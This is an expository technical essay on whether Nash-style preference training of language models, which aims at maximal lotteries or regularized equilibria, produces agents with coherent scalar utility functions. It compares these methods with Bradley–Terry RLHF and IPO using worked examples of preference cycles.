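# Do game-theoretic preference objectives produce agents with coherent scalar goals?

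## What does it mean to train a model to win pairwise comparisons?

Developers train large language models in two broad stages. A model first learns to predict text. Developers then fine-tune it so that its answers suit the people who will read them. Much of the data for fine-tuning comes from people who compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one. Developers usually turn these picks into scores and train the model to score highly. A newer group of methods leaves out the scores and trains the model to produce answers that win such comparisons, whatever the rival answer is.

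An agent that maximizes a score has a goal in a precise sense, because the score ranks every outcome it could bring about on a single scale. Some arguments about advanced AI rest on the premise that training, or an AI system's own reflection, will push it toward such a goal. But pairwise preferences don't always fit on a single scale. For example, a group of judges can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. A model trained to win under such judges might still maximize some score, or its own preferences might be circular.

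A prompt is the text a user sends, and a response is what the model writes back. A policy, written π, is the model viewed as a rule that assigns each prompt a probability distribution over responses. A judge is the person or model that picks between two responses. The win probability P(y ≻ y') is the chance that a randomly drawn judge prefers response y to response y' for a given prompt. Ties count as half a win for each side, so P(y ≻ y') and P(y' ≻ y) add up to 1, and any response wins against a copy of itself with probability 1/2. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) extends this idea to whole policies by defining P(π ≻ π') as the average probability that a response drawn from π wins against one drawn from π'.

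### The standard route: one score per response

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard pipeline. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, lay out its two steps. The developers first collect comparisons and fit a reward model, a function r that gives each response one number. The fit usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which ties scores to win probabilities by

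P(y ≻ y') = σ(r(y) − r(y')), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

If two responses have equal scores, each is equally likely to win, and if their scores differ by about 2.2, the higher-scoring response wins nine times in ten. The first step fits the scoring function r to make the recorded choices as likely as possible. The second step uses reinforcement learning to change the policy to raise the expected value of r, minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model.

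The Bradley–Terry formula is a strong assumption because it requires odds to multiply along a chain of comparisons, and real judges' choices need not follow that rule. If A beats B with odds of 9 to 1, and B beats C with odds of 7 to 3, then under the formula A has to beat C with odds of 21 to 1, or about 95 percent of the time.

When they don't, the fitted r ranks responses by their Borda score in an idealized case that Halpern and colleagues analyze, with unlimited data and a separately adjustable score for every response. A response's Borda score is its average win probability against the responses that supplied the comparisons. At the best fit, the average win rate that the model predicts for each response equals the response's actual average win rate. The predicted rate rises with r, so r puts the responses in order of their actual average win rates.

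A response's average win rate depends on which other responses it is compared with. In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) give an example in which five people are asked for their favourite colour. Two rank red first, then green, then blue, and three rank blue first, then red, then green. A majority prefers blue to either other colour, but red has the highest Borda count, with 7 points to blue's 6 and green's 2. When the researchers used RLHF to fine-tune a small language model (Gemma 2, with two billion parameters) on 2,048 simulated comparisons from this population, it put nearly all its probability on red. When they removed green from the options, the same procedure produced a model that answered blue. The experiment used only one prompt and three one-word answers, but it confirms that the theory describes what the training does in this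 simple case.

Even when the Bradley–Terry formula is exactly right, the policy with the highest expected score can lose to another policy in more than half of comparisons. Munos and colleagues take three responses with scores 0, log 9 and log 2, and suppose the policy must give the response scoring 0 twice the probability of the one scoring log 9. The policy with the highest expected score mixes those two, for an average of about 0.73. Always giving the response that scores log 2 averages only about 0.69, but it narrowly beats the mixture, winning 50 comparisons out of 99. The results differ because a large score on a few occasions can make up for many small losses in the average, whereas a win counts as one win however large the gap in scores.

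### What counts as a coherent scalar goal

The pipeline above is built to train toward a single number per response. To determine whether another kind of training in effect does the same, we need a test of preferences that doesn't assume such a number exists. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern supplied one in the 1940s for preferences over lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. Here the outcomes are responses to a prompt, and a policy's distribution over them is a lottery.

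Write X ⪰ Y for "X is at least as good as Y" by the agent's lights, and X ~ Y when each is at least as good as the other. Following the statement in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), the four axioms are:

- Completeness: for any X and Y, either X ⪰ Y or Y ⪰ X.
- Transitivity: if X ⪰ Y and Y ⪰ Z, then X ⪰ Z.
- Continuity: if X ⪰ Y ⪰ Z, there is some probability p such that a lottery giving X with probability p and Z otherwise is exactly as good as Y.
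- Independence: if X ⪰ Y, then for any Z and any p, the lottery giving X with probability p and Z otherwise is at least as good as the lottery giving Y with probability p and Z otherwise.

Continuity rules out outcomes so good or so bad that even a tiny chance of them outweighs everything else. Independence means that the choice between two lotteries should not depend on a component they share. People often violate independence, most famously in the choices that the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953, and many of them don't think doing so is irrational.

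The theorem is that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a function u, giving one real number to each outcome, such that the agent always ranks lotteries by the expected value of u. The function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit. *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* (section *Preferences and Utility*) constructs u from a slightly longer list of axioms. The best outcome gets utility 1 and the worst gets 0. The utility of any outcome in between is the probability p at which the agent is indifferent between having that outcome for certain and taking a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. The textbook calls the result surprising because preferences might seem too many-sided for one number to capture.

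A coherent scalar goal, then, is a u of this kind: one score per outcome whose expected value the agent maximizes, whatever options are on offer. The theorem is about representation, so it does not require that the number sit anywhere inside the agent. It also gives a quick way to show that an agent has no such goal. If the agent strictly prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, then u(X) would have to exceed u(Y), u(Y) exceed u(Z), and u(Z) exceed u(X), which no numbers can do. (The standard defence of Transitivity is that an agent with such a cycle will pay to go round it and end up where it began.)

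### Sensible voters, cyclic majority

One might expect cycles only from confused judges. That is wrong, as the Marquis de Condorcet showed in the eighteenth century. Maura-Rivero and colleagues illustrate his paradox with three voters:

| | Ana | Bob | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st choice | red | green | blue |
| 2nd choice | blue | red | green |
| 3rd choice | green | blue | red |

Suppose three voters each have a consistent ranking of three colours. Ana prefers red to blue and blue to green. Bob prefers green to red and red to blue. Carla prefers blue to green and green to red. If we draw a voter at random, red beats blue, blue beats green, and green beats red, each with probability 2/3. No colour beats both of the others, so there is no Condorcet winner. These votes give a reward model no basis for ranking the colours, because all three have the same average win rate.

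Policies can beat one another in a cycle even when preferences between individual responses contain no cycle. Munos and colleagues show this by adapting an old puzzle about dice. Suppose the responses are the numbers 1 to 9 and every judge prefers the higher number. Policy A picks evenly among 2, 4 and 9, policy B among 1, 6 and 8, and policy C among 3, 5 and 7. A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each with probability 5/9. Winning more often than not is therefore different from having a higher expected score, even when every response has a score. In this case the cycle does little harm to training, since a policy that always answers 9 beats all three.

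### The game-theoretic objective and the maximal lottery

Munos and colleagues propose to train on the comparisons directly. Instead of a reward model they fit a preference model, which takes two responses at once and estimates the probability that a judge prefers one to the other. Nothing in it forces the estimates to fit on a scale. They then look for the policy

π* = arg max over π of min over π' of P(π ≻ π').

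The inner part of this objective is a candidate policy π's win rate against the rival π' that does best against it. The outer part selects the π for which this worst-case win rate is highest. In the ideal case, a policy can set its distribution separately for every prompt, so the problem splits into one game per prompt, and we can consider a single prompt from here on without losing generality.

Two players each choose a distribution over responses, and each player's payoff is the probability that its own response wins. The two payoffs always add up to 1. Von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem covers such games if there are finitely many moves and the players can randomize. (Responses up to some maximum length form a finite set.) By the theorem, for some value v, the first player can guarantee a win probability of at least v, and the second can keep it from exceeding v. Since the players have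 the same moves and the same aims, the most the second player can guarantee itself is also v. That amount must equal 1 − v because the payoffs add up to 1, so v = 1/2.

There is always a distribution over responses that wins at least half the time against every other distribution. Social choice theorists, who study how groups turn many preferences into one decision, call it a maximal lottery. If there is a Condorcet winner, the maximal lottery always picks that response. If there is none because majority preferences form a cycle, the lottery spreads its probability over several responses. Ties can allow more than one maximal lottery, but *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (Brandl and Brandt, 2026) notes that there is exactly one whenever an odd number of voters each submit a strict ranking.

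Several people have invented this idea. In 1965, Germain Kreweras proposed a version that used only the direction of each majority, not its size. In 1984, Peter Fishburn developed the version that also uses the size. Machine learning researchers rediscovered it as the "von Neumann winner" while studying dueling bandits, a problem in which an algorithm repeatedly picks two options and learns only which one won. In 2023, Munos and colleagues applied the objective to language models as Nash learning from human feedback, named after the Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Maura-Rivero and colleagues then proved that its solution is a maximal lottery. The only gap they had to close was that the voting rule counts an indifferent voter as half a vote for each side, while comparison data record only a pick. The two are equivalent if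 indifferent judges pick at random.

Theoretical results explain some of the appeal of maximal lotteries. Brandl and Brandt prove that, under mild background conditions, maximal lotteries are the only rule that meets two consistency requirements. First, if two separate electorates both choose a lottery, the combined electorate must choose it too. Second, when several options are variants of one another, the rule must give the same result whether it considers them all at once or first sets the group's total probability and then divides it among them. Halpern and colleagues report a welfare result, which assumes that each judge has a hidden utility for every response and picks between responses according to the Bradley–Terry formula. Under these assumptions, the maximal lottery's worst-case loss of average utility is, to leading order, as small as any rule can achieve from one anonymous comparison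 per judge. When the judges' picks are highly sensitive to utility, the guarantee for the score-based approach is worse by a factor of at least about two.

The difference also appears in training. Maura-Rivero and colleagues fine-tuned the same small model on Ana, Bob and Carla's preferences with Self-Play Preference Optimization, one of the methods that aim at a maximal lottery. The resulting model named each colour about a third of the time. The RLHF version produced only green, although the votes give green no overall advantage.

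### Three responses in a circle

A symmetric cycle like the colours hides a good deal, because everything in it comes out equal. A lopsided one is more useful. Take three responses A, B and C with

P(A ≻ B) = 0.9, P(B ≻ C) = 0.7, P(C ≻ A) = 0.6.

Response A wins 40 percent of the time against C, C wins 30 percent against B, and B wins 10 percent against A. No single response is a safe choice, because each one usually loses to one of the others.

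To find the maximal lottery, it helps to work with margins, the win probability minus the loss probability. The margin of A over B is 0.8, of B over C 0.4, and of C over A 0.2. Let a, b and c be the probabilities that the lottery gives to the three responses. None of them may have a positive margin against the lottery, or it would beat the lottery more than half the time. The lottery's margin against itself is zero, and this is the average of the three responses' margins, weighted by a, b and c. An average of numbers that are never positive can only be zero if each number that carries any weight is zero. All three responses do carry weight: leave one out, and the better of the remaining pair takes all the probability, only to lose to the one left out. That gives three equations:

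- for A: 0.8b − 0.2c = 0, so c = 4b
- for B: 0.4c − 0.8a = 0, so c = 2a
- for C: 0.2a − 0.4b = 0, so a = 2b

The probabilities stand in the ratio 2 : 1 : 4, so the maximal lottery gives A with probability 2/7, B with probability 1/7 and C with probability 4/7. Going back to win probabilities confirms it:

- A against the lottery: (2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.9 + 4 × 0.4)/7 = 3.5/7 = 1/2
- B against the lottery: (2 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.5 + 4 × 0.7)/7 = 3.5/7 = 1/2
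- C against the lottery: (2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.3 + 4 × 0.5)/7 = 3.5/7 = 1/2

C gets the largest share even though its one victory is the narrowest of the three. Only B beats C, and B can't appear often because A beats it easily. In any cycle of three, each response's share is proportional to the margin in the contest between the other two.

The score-based route gives a different answer. If the comparisons cover the three pairs evenly, the average win rates against the other two responses are 0.65 for A, 0.45 for C and 0.40 for B. The best Bradley–Terry fit puts A about 0.55 above C and 0.69 above B. It predicts that A beats C 63 percent of the time and that C beats B 53 percent of the time, so it picks the wrong winner for two of the three pairs. A policy that maximizes this score always answers A, even though C wins most comparisons with A. The ranking also depends on how often each response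 appears in the comparison data. If 80 percent of the responses are C, with A and B at 10 percent each, the fitted score ranks B first.

Unlike the numbers in the colour example, these could not come from judges who all have consistent rankings. Any ranking of three responses agrees with at most two of the claims "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", so among consistent judges the three win probabilities can add up to at most 2, which is the total for Ana, Bob and Carla. Here the sum is 2.2, so at least a fifth of the judges would have to hold all three preferences at once. The numbers could also come from a learned preference model, which has no built-in consistency. The derivation is the same in either case because the maximal lottery depends only on the win probabilities.

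A policy trained all the way to this lottery can be described in two ways. The first is as a maximizer. If we fix an opponent, say the maximal lottery itself, each response has a single score, its chance of beating that opponent. The expected score ranks every distribution over responses, just as a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility would, and no policy scores higher against the maximal lottery than the trained one. The second is as an agent that has adopted the judges' preferences, including the cycle, and mixes its responses because each one loses to some other. Such an agent would choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, and no fixed set of scores could reproduce those three choices.

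## Does the resulting policy maximize its chance of winning against a fixed opponent?

A response y's fixed-opponent score is u(y) = P(y ≻ μ), its chance of beating a fixed policy μ. An agent that maximizes the average of this score has a scalar goal. There is a short argument that a policy trained all the way to a maximal lottery maximizes this average.

### The maximal lottery is a best reply to itself

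Let π* be a maximal lottery. No policy beats it more than half the time, and it wins exactly half the time against a copy of itself. So π* maximizes the expected value of u(y) = P(y ≻ π*). Game theorists call such a policy a best reply to itself. Conversely, any policy that is a best reply to itself is a maximal lottery, because no rival beats it more than half the time. The training objective therefore requires the policy to maximize this score.

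A theorem from statistics supports the same conclusion. It concerns a statistician who must choose a decision rule without knowing the true state of the world. The rule's risk in a given state is its expected loss there. A rule is admissible if no other rule does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. It is a Bayes rule if it has the lowest average risk under some prior, which is a set of probability weights on the states. *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions* (Wald, 1947) proved under weak conditions that a statistician loses nothing by considering only Bayes rules. *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk* (Duanmu and Roy, 2016) includes a sharper statement that, with finitely many states and finite losses, every admissible rule is a Bayes rule.

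To apply this to language models, we can treat the rival's response as the unknown state, the policy as the decision rule, and the chance of losing the comparison as the risk. A prior is then a probability distribution over rival responses, which is an opponent policy. The responses form a finite set, so the conditions hold, and every admissible policy maximizes its win probability against some fixed opponent. The conditions matter because, as Duanmu and Roy note, there are known cases with infinitely many states in which admissible rules are not Bayes.

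*Aggregation of Pareto optimal models* (2021) sketches the geometric proof. Each policy is a point whose coordinates are its chances of losing to each response. Any mix of two policies is also a policy, so the points form a convex set. An admissible policy lies on the lower edge of this set, where no coordinate can fall unless another rises. A flat surface touches the set at that point, with the whole set on one side. The direction perpendicular to the surface gives the weights of the prior, and under those weights no other policy has a lower average chance of losing.

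A maximal lottery π* maximizes its chance of winning against at least one fixed opponent, π* itself. *When is statistical evidence strong enough?* (2026), which concerns the value of collecting data, uses a short chain of inequalities that also works here. Statisticians call a prior least favourable if it makes the lowest achievable average loss as high as possible. Let V be that loss. The minimax rule, whose worst-case loss is smallest, can't have an average loss below V under this prior. Its average loss also can't exceed its worst-case loss, which equals V by the minimax theorem, so the minimax rule is optimal for the prior. In the preference game V is 1/2, and π* is a least favourable opponent because no reply to it wins more than half the time. Wald's theorem and the self-reply argument both give a score of 1/2.

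### Every response in the mix scores the same

But many other policies also maximize this score. A, B and C each win exactly half the time against their maximal lottery. The same is true of the responses in any maximal lottery, because their average win rate against it is 1/2 and none can score above 1/2. Any other mix of those responses therefore also wins half the time.

When there is a Condorcet winner this does no harm. The lottery contains one response, every other response scores below 1/2 against it, and the score has a single best policy. In a cycle the score is flat. Take the three responses from before, with P(A ≻ B) = 0.9, P(B ≻ C) = 0.7 and P(C ≻ A) = 0.6, and the maximal lottery that gives them probabilities of 2/7, 1/7 and 4/7:

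| Policy | Win rate against the maximal lottery | Worst-case win rate | Strongest rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0.50 | 0.40 | C |
| Always B | 0.50 | 0.10 | A |
| Always C | 0.50 | 0.30 | B |
| A, B and C equally often | 0.50 | 0.40 | A |
| Maximal lottery | 0.50 | 0.50 | none |

An agent whose only goal was to beat the maximal lottery would have no reason to prefer the trained policy to always answering A or always answering B, even though C beats A 60 percent of the time and A beats B 90 percent of the time. The trained policy is therefore only one of several that serve this scalar goal equally well.

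A policy that mixes two or more responses is never the only optimum of a scalar goal, whatever score is used. Its expected score is a weighted average of the responses' scores, so it can't exceed the score of the best response. If the policy is optimal, each response in it must be optimal too, so always giving any one of them would score just as well.

The worst-case win rate in the table's third column does select the maximal lottery. It is also one number per policy, but it isn't the expected value of any score, because the lottery reaches 0.50 while the answers it mixes reach only 0.40, 0.10 and 0.30. An agent that ranked policies this way would violate Independence. It would rank A above C (0.40 against 0.30), so Independence would require it to rank A at least as high as an even mix of A and C, but it would rank the mix higher, at 0.45. The guarantee of one half also depends on mixing,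 since an agent confined to a single answer could guarantee no more than 0.40 here. *Statistical minimax theorems via nonstandard analysis* (2022) notes that the finite minimax theorem fails without randomized rules.

Wald's theorem is weaker support than it appears, because it covers too many policies. *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) states that when there are finitely many states, any rule that is Bayes under a prior with positive weight on every state is admissible. The maximal lottery puts positive weight on A, B and C, and every policy ties against it. So every policy in the example is admissible, including the one that always answers B. Each maximizes its win rate against some fixed opponent, so we learn almost nothing about an agent from the existence of such an opponent.

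The choice of opponent is also somewhat circular, because computing u(y) = P(y ≻ π*) requires first solving the game for π*. In this example, π* is optimal only against itself. Suppose the opponent instead gives A, B and C with probabilities of 30, 14 and 56 percent, each within two percentage points of its probability under the maximal lottery. The three responses then win with probabilities of 0.500, 0.492 and 0.502, so the only optimal policy is always to answer C. The opponent that makes the mix optimal also changes whenever the set of available responses changes.

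### An opponent chosen in advance

Things look different if the developers choose the opponent before training and leave it alone. Let it give A, B and C equally often. The scores are then

- A: (0.5 + 0.9 + 0.4)/3 = 0.600
- B: (0.1 + 0.5 + 0.7)/3 = 0.433
- C: (0.6 + 0.3 + 0.5)/3 = 0.467

There are no ties, so the only optimal policy always answers A. These are Borda scores, unlike the averages given earlier (0.65, 0.40 and 0.45), which left out each response's comparison with itself. An agent trained on Borda scores has a scalar goal that fully determines what it does.

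The developers' choice of opponent matters a great deal. Against the earlier mix of 80 percent C, 10 percent A and 10 percent B, A scores 0.46, B scores 0.62 and C scores 0.49, so the best policy always answers B.

Identity preference optimization (IPO), a method that Azar and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains language models against an opponent of this kind. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives its objective as

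maximize over π: P(π ≻ μ) − τ KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where μ is the fixed opponent, π_ref is the reference policy from which training starts, and τ sets the size of a penalty for moving away from it. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) takes the reference policy as the opponent too, and writes IPO as ordinary RLHF with an unusual reward: the probability that a response beats one drawn from the reference policy.

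IPO doesn't need reinforcement learning to maximize this reward. For each recorded comparison, it looks at how strongly the trained policy favours the winner over the loser, relative to how strongly the reference policy does:

h = log [π(winner) π_ref(loser) / (π(loser) π_ref(winner))].

The loss for that comparison is (h − 1/(2τ))², so training pulls h toward 1/(2τ). If judges always agree about a pair, every comparison pulls in the same direction. If they split evenly, each response wins half the time and the pulls cancel. If they split 70 to 30 and the pair are the only two responses, the best h for the favoured one is 40 percent of 1/(2τ). *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (2025) proves that the policies with the lowest IPO loss are exactly those that maximize the penalized win probability. Apart from the penalty, then, IPO is a clear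 case of maximizing the chance of winning against a fixed opponent. The game-theoretic objective differs by letting the opponent vary.

### A reward model carries an opponent with it

Standard RLHF resembles IPO here, because the fitted Bradley–Terry reward also ranks responses by their Borda scores. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) showed that this holds even when judges differ in ways that the data don't record, such as their goals or expertise. Halpern and colleagues trace the underlying identity to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, and note that Bradley and Terry, among others, later rediscovered it. In effect, the reward model scores responses against a fixed opponent, the distribution that produced the training pairs, even though nobody chose it for that purpose.

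Munos and colleagues prove that this dependence is unavoidable whenever the Bradley–Terry formula is not exactly right. Predicted and actual average win rates agree at the best fit, but the fit can still be wrong about a particular pair. In the running example, it predicts that A beats C 63 percent of the time, when the actual rate is 40 percent. If the judges' preferences stay the same but C appears more often in new data, A's actual average win rate moves toward 40 percent, while the average predicted by the old scores moves toward 63 percent. The two averages no longer match, so the old scores can't be the best fit to the new data, and some difference between scores has to change.

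A preference model avoids this in the ideal case, because it estimates each pair's win probability separately, and that probability doesn't depend on how often the pair comes up. With limited data, it will still be more accurate for common pairs than rare ones, as Munos and colleagues acknowledge.

For language models, the sampling distribution is rather arbitrary. Halpern and colleagues point out that a model may produce many near-copies of one answer that differ only in wording or length. Eight paraphrases of C alongside one copy each of A and B would match the opponent above that plays C 80 percent of the time, and would put B at the top. The maximal lottery would keep A at 2/7 and B at 1/7, and divide C's 4/7 among the paraphrases. They also report that many developers reduce the judgments on each pair to a single majority label before fitting the reward. The reward then ranks responses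 by how many majority contests they win. A, B and C each win one, so they would all get the same score under even sampling. The same judges can thus yield a reward that favours A, one that favours B, or one that favours none of the three, depending on how developers sample responses and aggregate judgments.

### When the judges shift slightly

Munos and colleagues give another example of how differently the two approaches can behave. Three types of judges compare responses y₁, y₂ and y₃. Type 1 always prefers y₂ to y₁, type 2 always prefers y₁ to y₃, and type 3 always prefers y₃ to y₂. On every other pair, each type chooses at random. If the types are equally common, the majority preferences form a cycle with equal margins, and the maximal lottery picks each response a third of the time.

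If type 1 makes up 1/3 − ε of the population and each other type makes up 1/3 + ε/2, the maximal lottery gives y₁ and y₂ probability 1/3 + ε/2 each and y₃ probability 1/3 − ε. Moving ε from 0.01 to −0.01 increases type 1's share of the population by two percentage points and changes the lottery's probabilities from about 33.8, 33.8 and 32.3 percent to about 32.8, 32.8 and 34.3 percent. The same change barely moves the reward model's scores, but a policy that maximizes them switches from always answering y₁ to always answering y₂.

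The jump comes from maximizing an average score. Unless the top responses tie exactly, the maximizing policy puts all its probability on one response, so a tiny change in the scores can move all of it to another. Munos and colleagues think the near-even mix better reflects a divided population.

The equilibrium doesn't always change this smoothly. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) considers two responses and a population that is split almost evenly. If slightly more than half of the judges prefer y₁, both RLHF and the game-theoretic objective always give y₁, and if the majority flips, both switch entirely to y₂. A jump can also happen with more than two responses, when a preference cycle breaks. In the A, B, C example, let C's win probability against A fall gradually from 0.6 toward 0.5. The maximal lottery moves smoothly toward choosing A a third of the time and C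 two thirds. Once the probability drops below 0.5, A beats both of the others and the lottery always chooses A. Because the game-theoretic objective can also produce jumps, a model's sudden switch between answers doesn't show that it is maximizing a reward.

### When one score is right against every opponent

So far the payoff in the game has been the win probability itself. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, ask what happens if developers apply some function Ψ to each win probability first and then play the game with payoffs Ψ(P(y ≻ y')). One choice of Ψ gives the most favourable case for a scalar goal. Let Ψ(t) = log(t/(1 − t)), the log-odds of winning, and suppose the judges follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly. Taking log-odds undoes the σ in that formula:

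Ψ(P(y ≻ y')) = r(y) − r(y').

For whole policies, the payoff is π's average reward r minus the opponent's. Because π can't affect the opponent's average, its best reply to any opponent, fixed or not, is to maximize its own. The game therefore reduces to standard RLHF without its penalty.

With raw win probabilities and the same judges, the response with the highest r is still the best reply to every opponent, because σ(r(y) − r(y')) increases with r(y). But the score is the average of this quantity over the opponent's responses, so it depends on the opponent, and two opponents can lead to different rankings of mixed policies. Exact Bradley–Terry preferences are also a special case, and Shi and colleagues cite a proof that they are vanishingly rare if each judge is equally likely to have any possible ranking.

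When preferences run in a cycle, no transformation of this sort produces a score that is right against everyone, but the choice of Ψ does change the mix. These are the solutions for A, B and C under three payoffs:

| Payoff for a win probability of t | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| t | 0.286 | 0.143 | 0.571 |
| log(t/(1 − t)) | 0.246 | 0.118 | 0.637 |
| +1 if t is above 1/2, −1 if below | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |

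Shi and colleagues work out which payoffs preserve the properties that make maximal lotteries attractive, assuming that no two responses tie exactly. The weakest of these properties is Condorcet consistency, which means that a Condorcet winner, if there is one, is the only solution. This holds if and only if Ψ(t) ≥ Ψ(1/2) for every t above 1/2 and Ψ(t) < Ψ(1/2) for every t below 1/2, so Ψ doesn't have to increase steadily. A learned preference model can be seen as a distorted version of the true win probabilities. For Condorcet consistency, it only has to identify the majority winner of each pair and give a response even odds against itself.

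A second property is that the solution should mix whenever there is no Condorcet winner. For payoffs that are continuous at 1/2 and already Condorcet consistent, this requires

Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) ≥ 2Ψ(1/2) for every t.

This condition means that a loss must not lower the payoff by more than the matching win raises it. To see why, suppose three responses beat one another in a cycle with probability 0.9, and each beats a fourth response with probability 0.51. Let Ψ(t) be t − 1/2 for wins and three times that for losses. Against an opponent who chooses evenly among the three, each response in the cycle has an average payoff of about −0.27, because the penalty for its loss is larger than the reward for its win. The fourth response gets −0.03. The solution is therefore to always give the fourth response, even though it loses to each of the others more often than it wins.

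The strictest condition, Smith consistency, requires that the solution never give a response from outside the Smith set, the smallest group of responses whose members all beat everything outside it. In the example just given, this set contains the three responses in the cycle. To be Smith consistent, a payoff continuous at 1/2 must satisfy the inequality above with equality, Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) = 2Ψ(1/2), and Ψ(t) must again be below Ψ(1/2) for every t below 1/2. The equality means that the two players still face the same game. Both the win probability and the log-odds satisfy the equality.

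The self-reply argument also depends on this symmetry. When it holds, the solution is again a best reply to itself, and every response in it ties. When it fails, the solution is a best reply to the other player's strategy, which may be different. For example, the policy that always gives the fourth response above is optimal against the even mix of the other three, but not against itself. In practice, symmetry can fail by accident. Shi and colleagues warn that several preference models in use don't guarantee that P(y ≻ y') and P(y' ≻ y) add up to 1, and *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) draws the same lesson from their theorem.

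### Mixing is not proportional representation

Shi and colleagues show that no reasonable payoff can make the probabilities in a maximal lottery match how opinion divides. They use preference matching as their standard, under which the target policy gives each response y with probability proportional to exp(r(y)) when the Bradley–Terry formula holds. With two responses and judges who split 51 to 49, the target policy would give the more popular response 51 percent of the time, whereas the maximal lottery would always give that response.

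They look for a payoff that a developer could compute from comparisons. The payoff of one response against another may depend only on the ratio x of their target probabilities, through some smooth function f(x), and every response must get the same payoff C against itself. Neither f nor C may depend on the target policy or on n, the number of possible responses. They prove that no such payoff has the target as its unique solution for every possible target.

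For the target to be the only solution, every rival response must do equally well against it. With five or more responses, this forces f to have the form a + b log x + c/x. Substituting this form back in shows that the rival responses do equally well only if b = 0 and C = a − c(n − 1). Since C can't depend on n, c must also be 0. The payoff is then the same constant for every pair, so every policy is a solution.

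If the payoff may depend on n, the number of possible responses to the prompt, preference matching becomes possible, and Shi and colleagues give a formula that achieves it. But for a language model, n is enormous and usually unknown. An earlier method by Xiao and colleagues achieves preference matching with a modified RLHF objective instead of a game.

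## What changes when the policy is kept close to a reference model?

A maximal lottery is the solution when training can move the policy anywhere. In practice, developers usually penalize the policy for moving away from the reference policy π_ref. Munos and colleagues give two reasons for this: a preference model may be more accurate on responses like those the reference policy produces, and developers may want to stay near a model they know to be safe. In *COMAL*, Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues (2024) add that the penalty makes training more stable. The penalty also breaks the ties that stopped the fixed-opponent score from selecting a particular mix of responses, which matters for the question of scalar goals.

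The charge is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y) log[π(y)/π_ref(y)],

where the sum runs over all responses. It is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. In the regularized game both players pay it, at a rate τ that the developers choose:

P_τ(π ≻ π') = P(π ≻ π') − τ KL(π ‖ π_ref) + τ KL(π' ‖ π_ref).

The rival's penalty is added to π's payoff, so the two players' payoffs still add up to 1. Munos and colleagues prove that this game has exactly one Nash equilibrium for any τ above zero. Both players use the same policy at that equilibrium. This policy is called the regularized equilibrium and is written π_τ below.

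### Deriving the equilibrium policy

Suppose the rival plays some fixed policy π', and write u(y) = P(y ≻ π') for each response's chance of beating it. The rival's charge is a constant, so the best reply is the policy π that maximizes

Σ π(y) u(y) − τ Σ π(y) log[π(y)/π_ref(y)].

To solve this, define a candidate policy

π̂(y) = π_ref(y) exp(u(y)/τ) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

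u(y) = τ log[π̂(y)/π_ref(y)] + τ log Z.

If we put this expression for u(y) into the objective, the terms in π_ref cancel and leave

τ log Z − τ KL(π ‖ π̂).

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is at its highest, zero, only when π equals π̂. So π̂ is the one and only best reply to π'. At equilibrium the policy is the best reply to itself, which means that

π_τ(y) is proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(P(y ≻ π_τ)/τ).

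Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, derive each player's best reply and get this same equation for both. Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, identify its solution as a quantal response equilibrium. The economists Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced this concept in 1995 for players who choose better options more often, but not always.

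In *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, Kang (2026) uses the same algebra to prove that the equilibrium is unique. Suppose π_τ and another policy ρ were both equilibria. Any policy gets 1/2 against itself, so ρ's payoff against π_τ is 1/2 − τ KL(ρ ‖ π_τ), and π_τ's payoff against ρ is 1/2 − τ KL(π_τ ‖ ρ). These payoffs must add to 1, so both divergences are zero and the two policies are the same.

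Kang also notes that training can't multiply or divide any response's probability by more than exp(1/τ), because win probabilities lie between 0 and 1. With τ = 0.5, that is a factor of about 7.4. Every response that the reference policy could give therefore keeps some probability, even when one response beats all the others. For example, if there are only two responses, the reference policy gives them equally often, and one beats the other 70 percent of the time, then the equilibrium with τ = 0.5 gives the preferred response only about 60 percent of the time. Unlike a maximal lottery, a regularized equilibrium always mixes, so mixing alone isn't evidence of a cycle.

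### The best case for a scalar goal

Suppose one group of developers reaches the equilibrium π_τ by playing the game against a changing opponent. A second group computes each response's chance of beating π_τ and uses those fixed numbers as the reward in ordinary RLHF, with the same reference policy and the same τ. The second group's objective is the one just solved, with π_τ as the rival, so its only optimum is π_τ. Maximizing a fixed score therefore gives the second group the same policy that the first group got from the game.

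This is a much stronger result than the one for the maximal lottery, where every mix of A, B and C tied. The running example shows what has changed. Let the reference policy give A, B and C equally often, with P(A ≻ B) = 0.9, P(B ≻ C) = 0.7, P(C ≻ A) = 0.6 and τ = 0.5. Solving the equation numerically gives

- A: probability 0.395, reward 0.579
- B: probability 0.280, reward 0.407
- C: probability 0.326, reward 0.483

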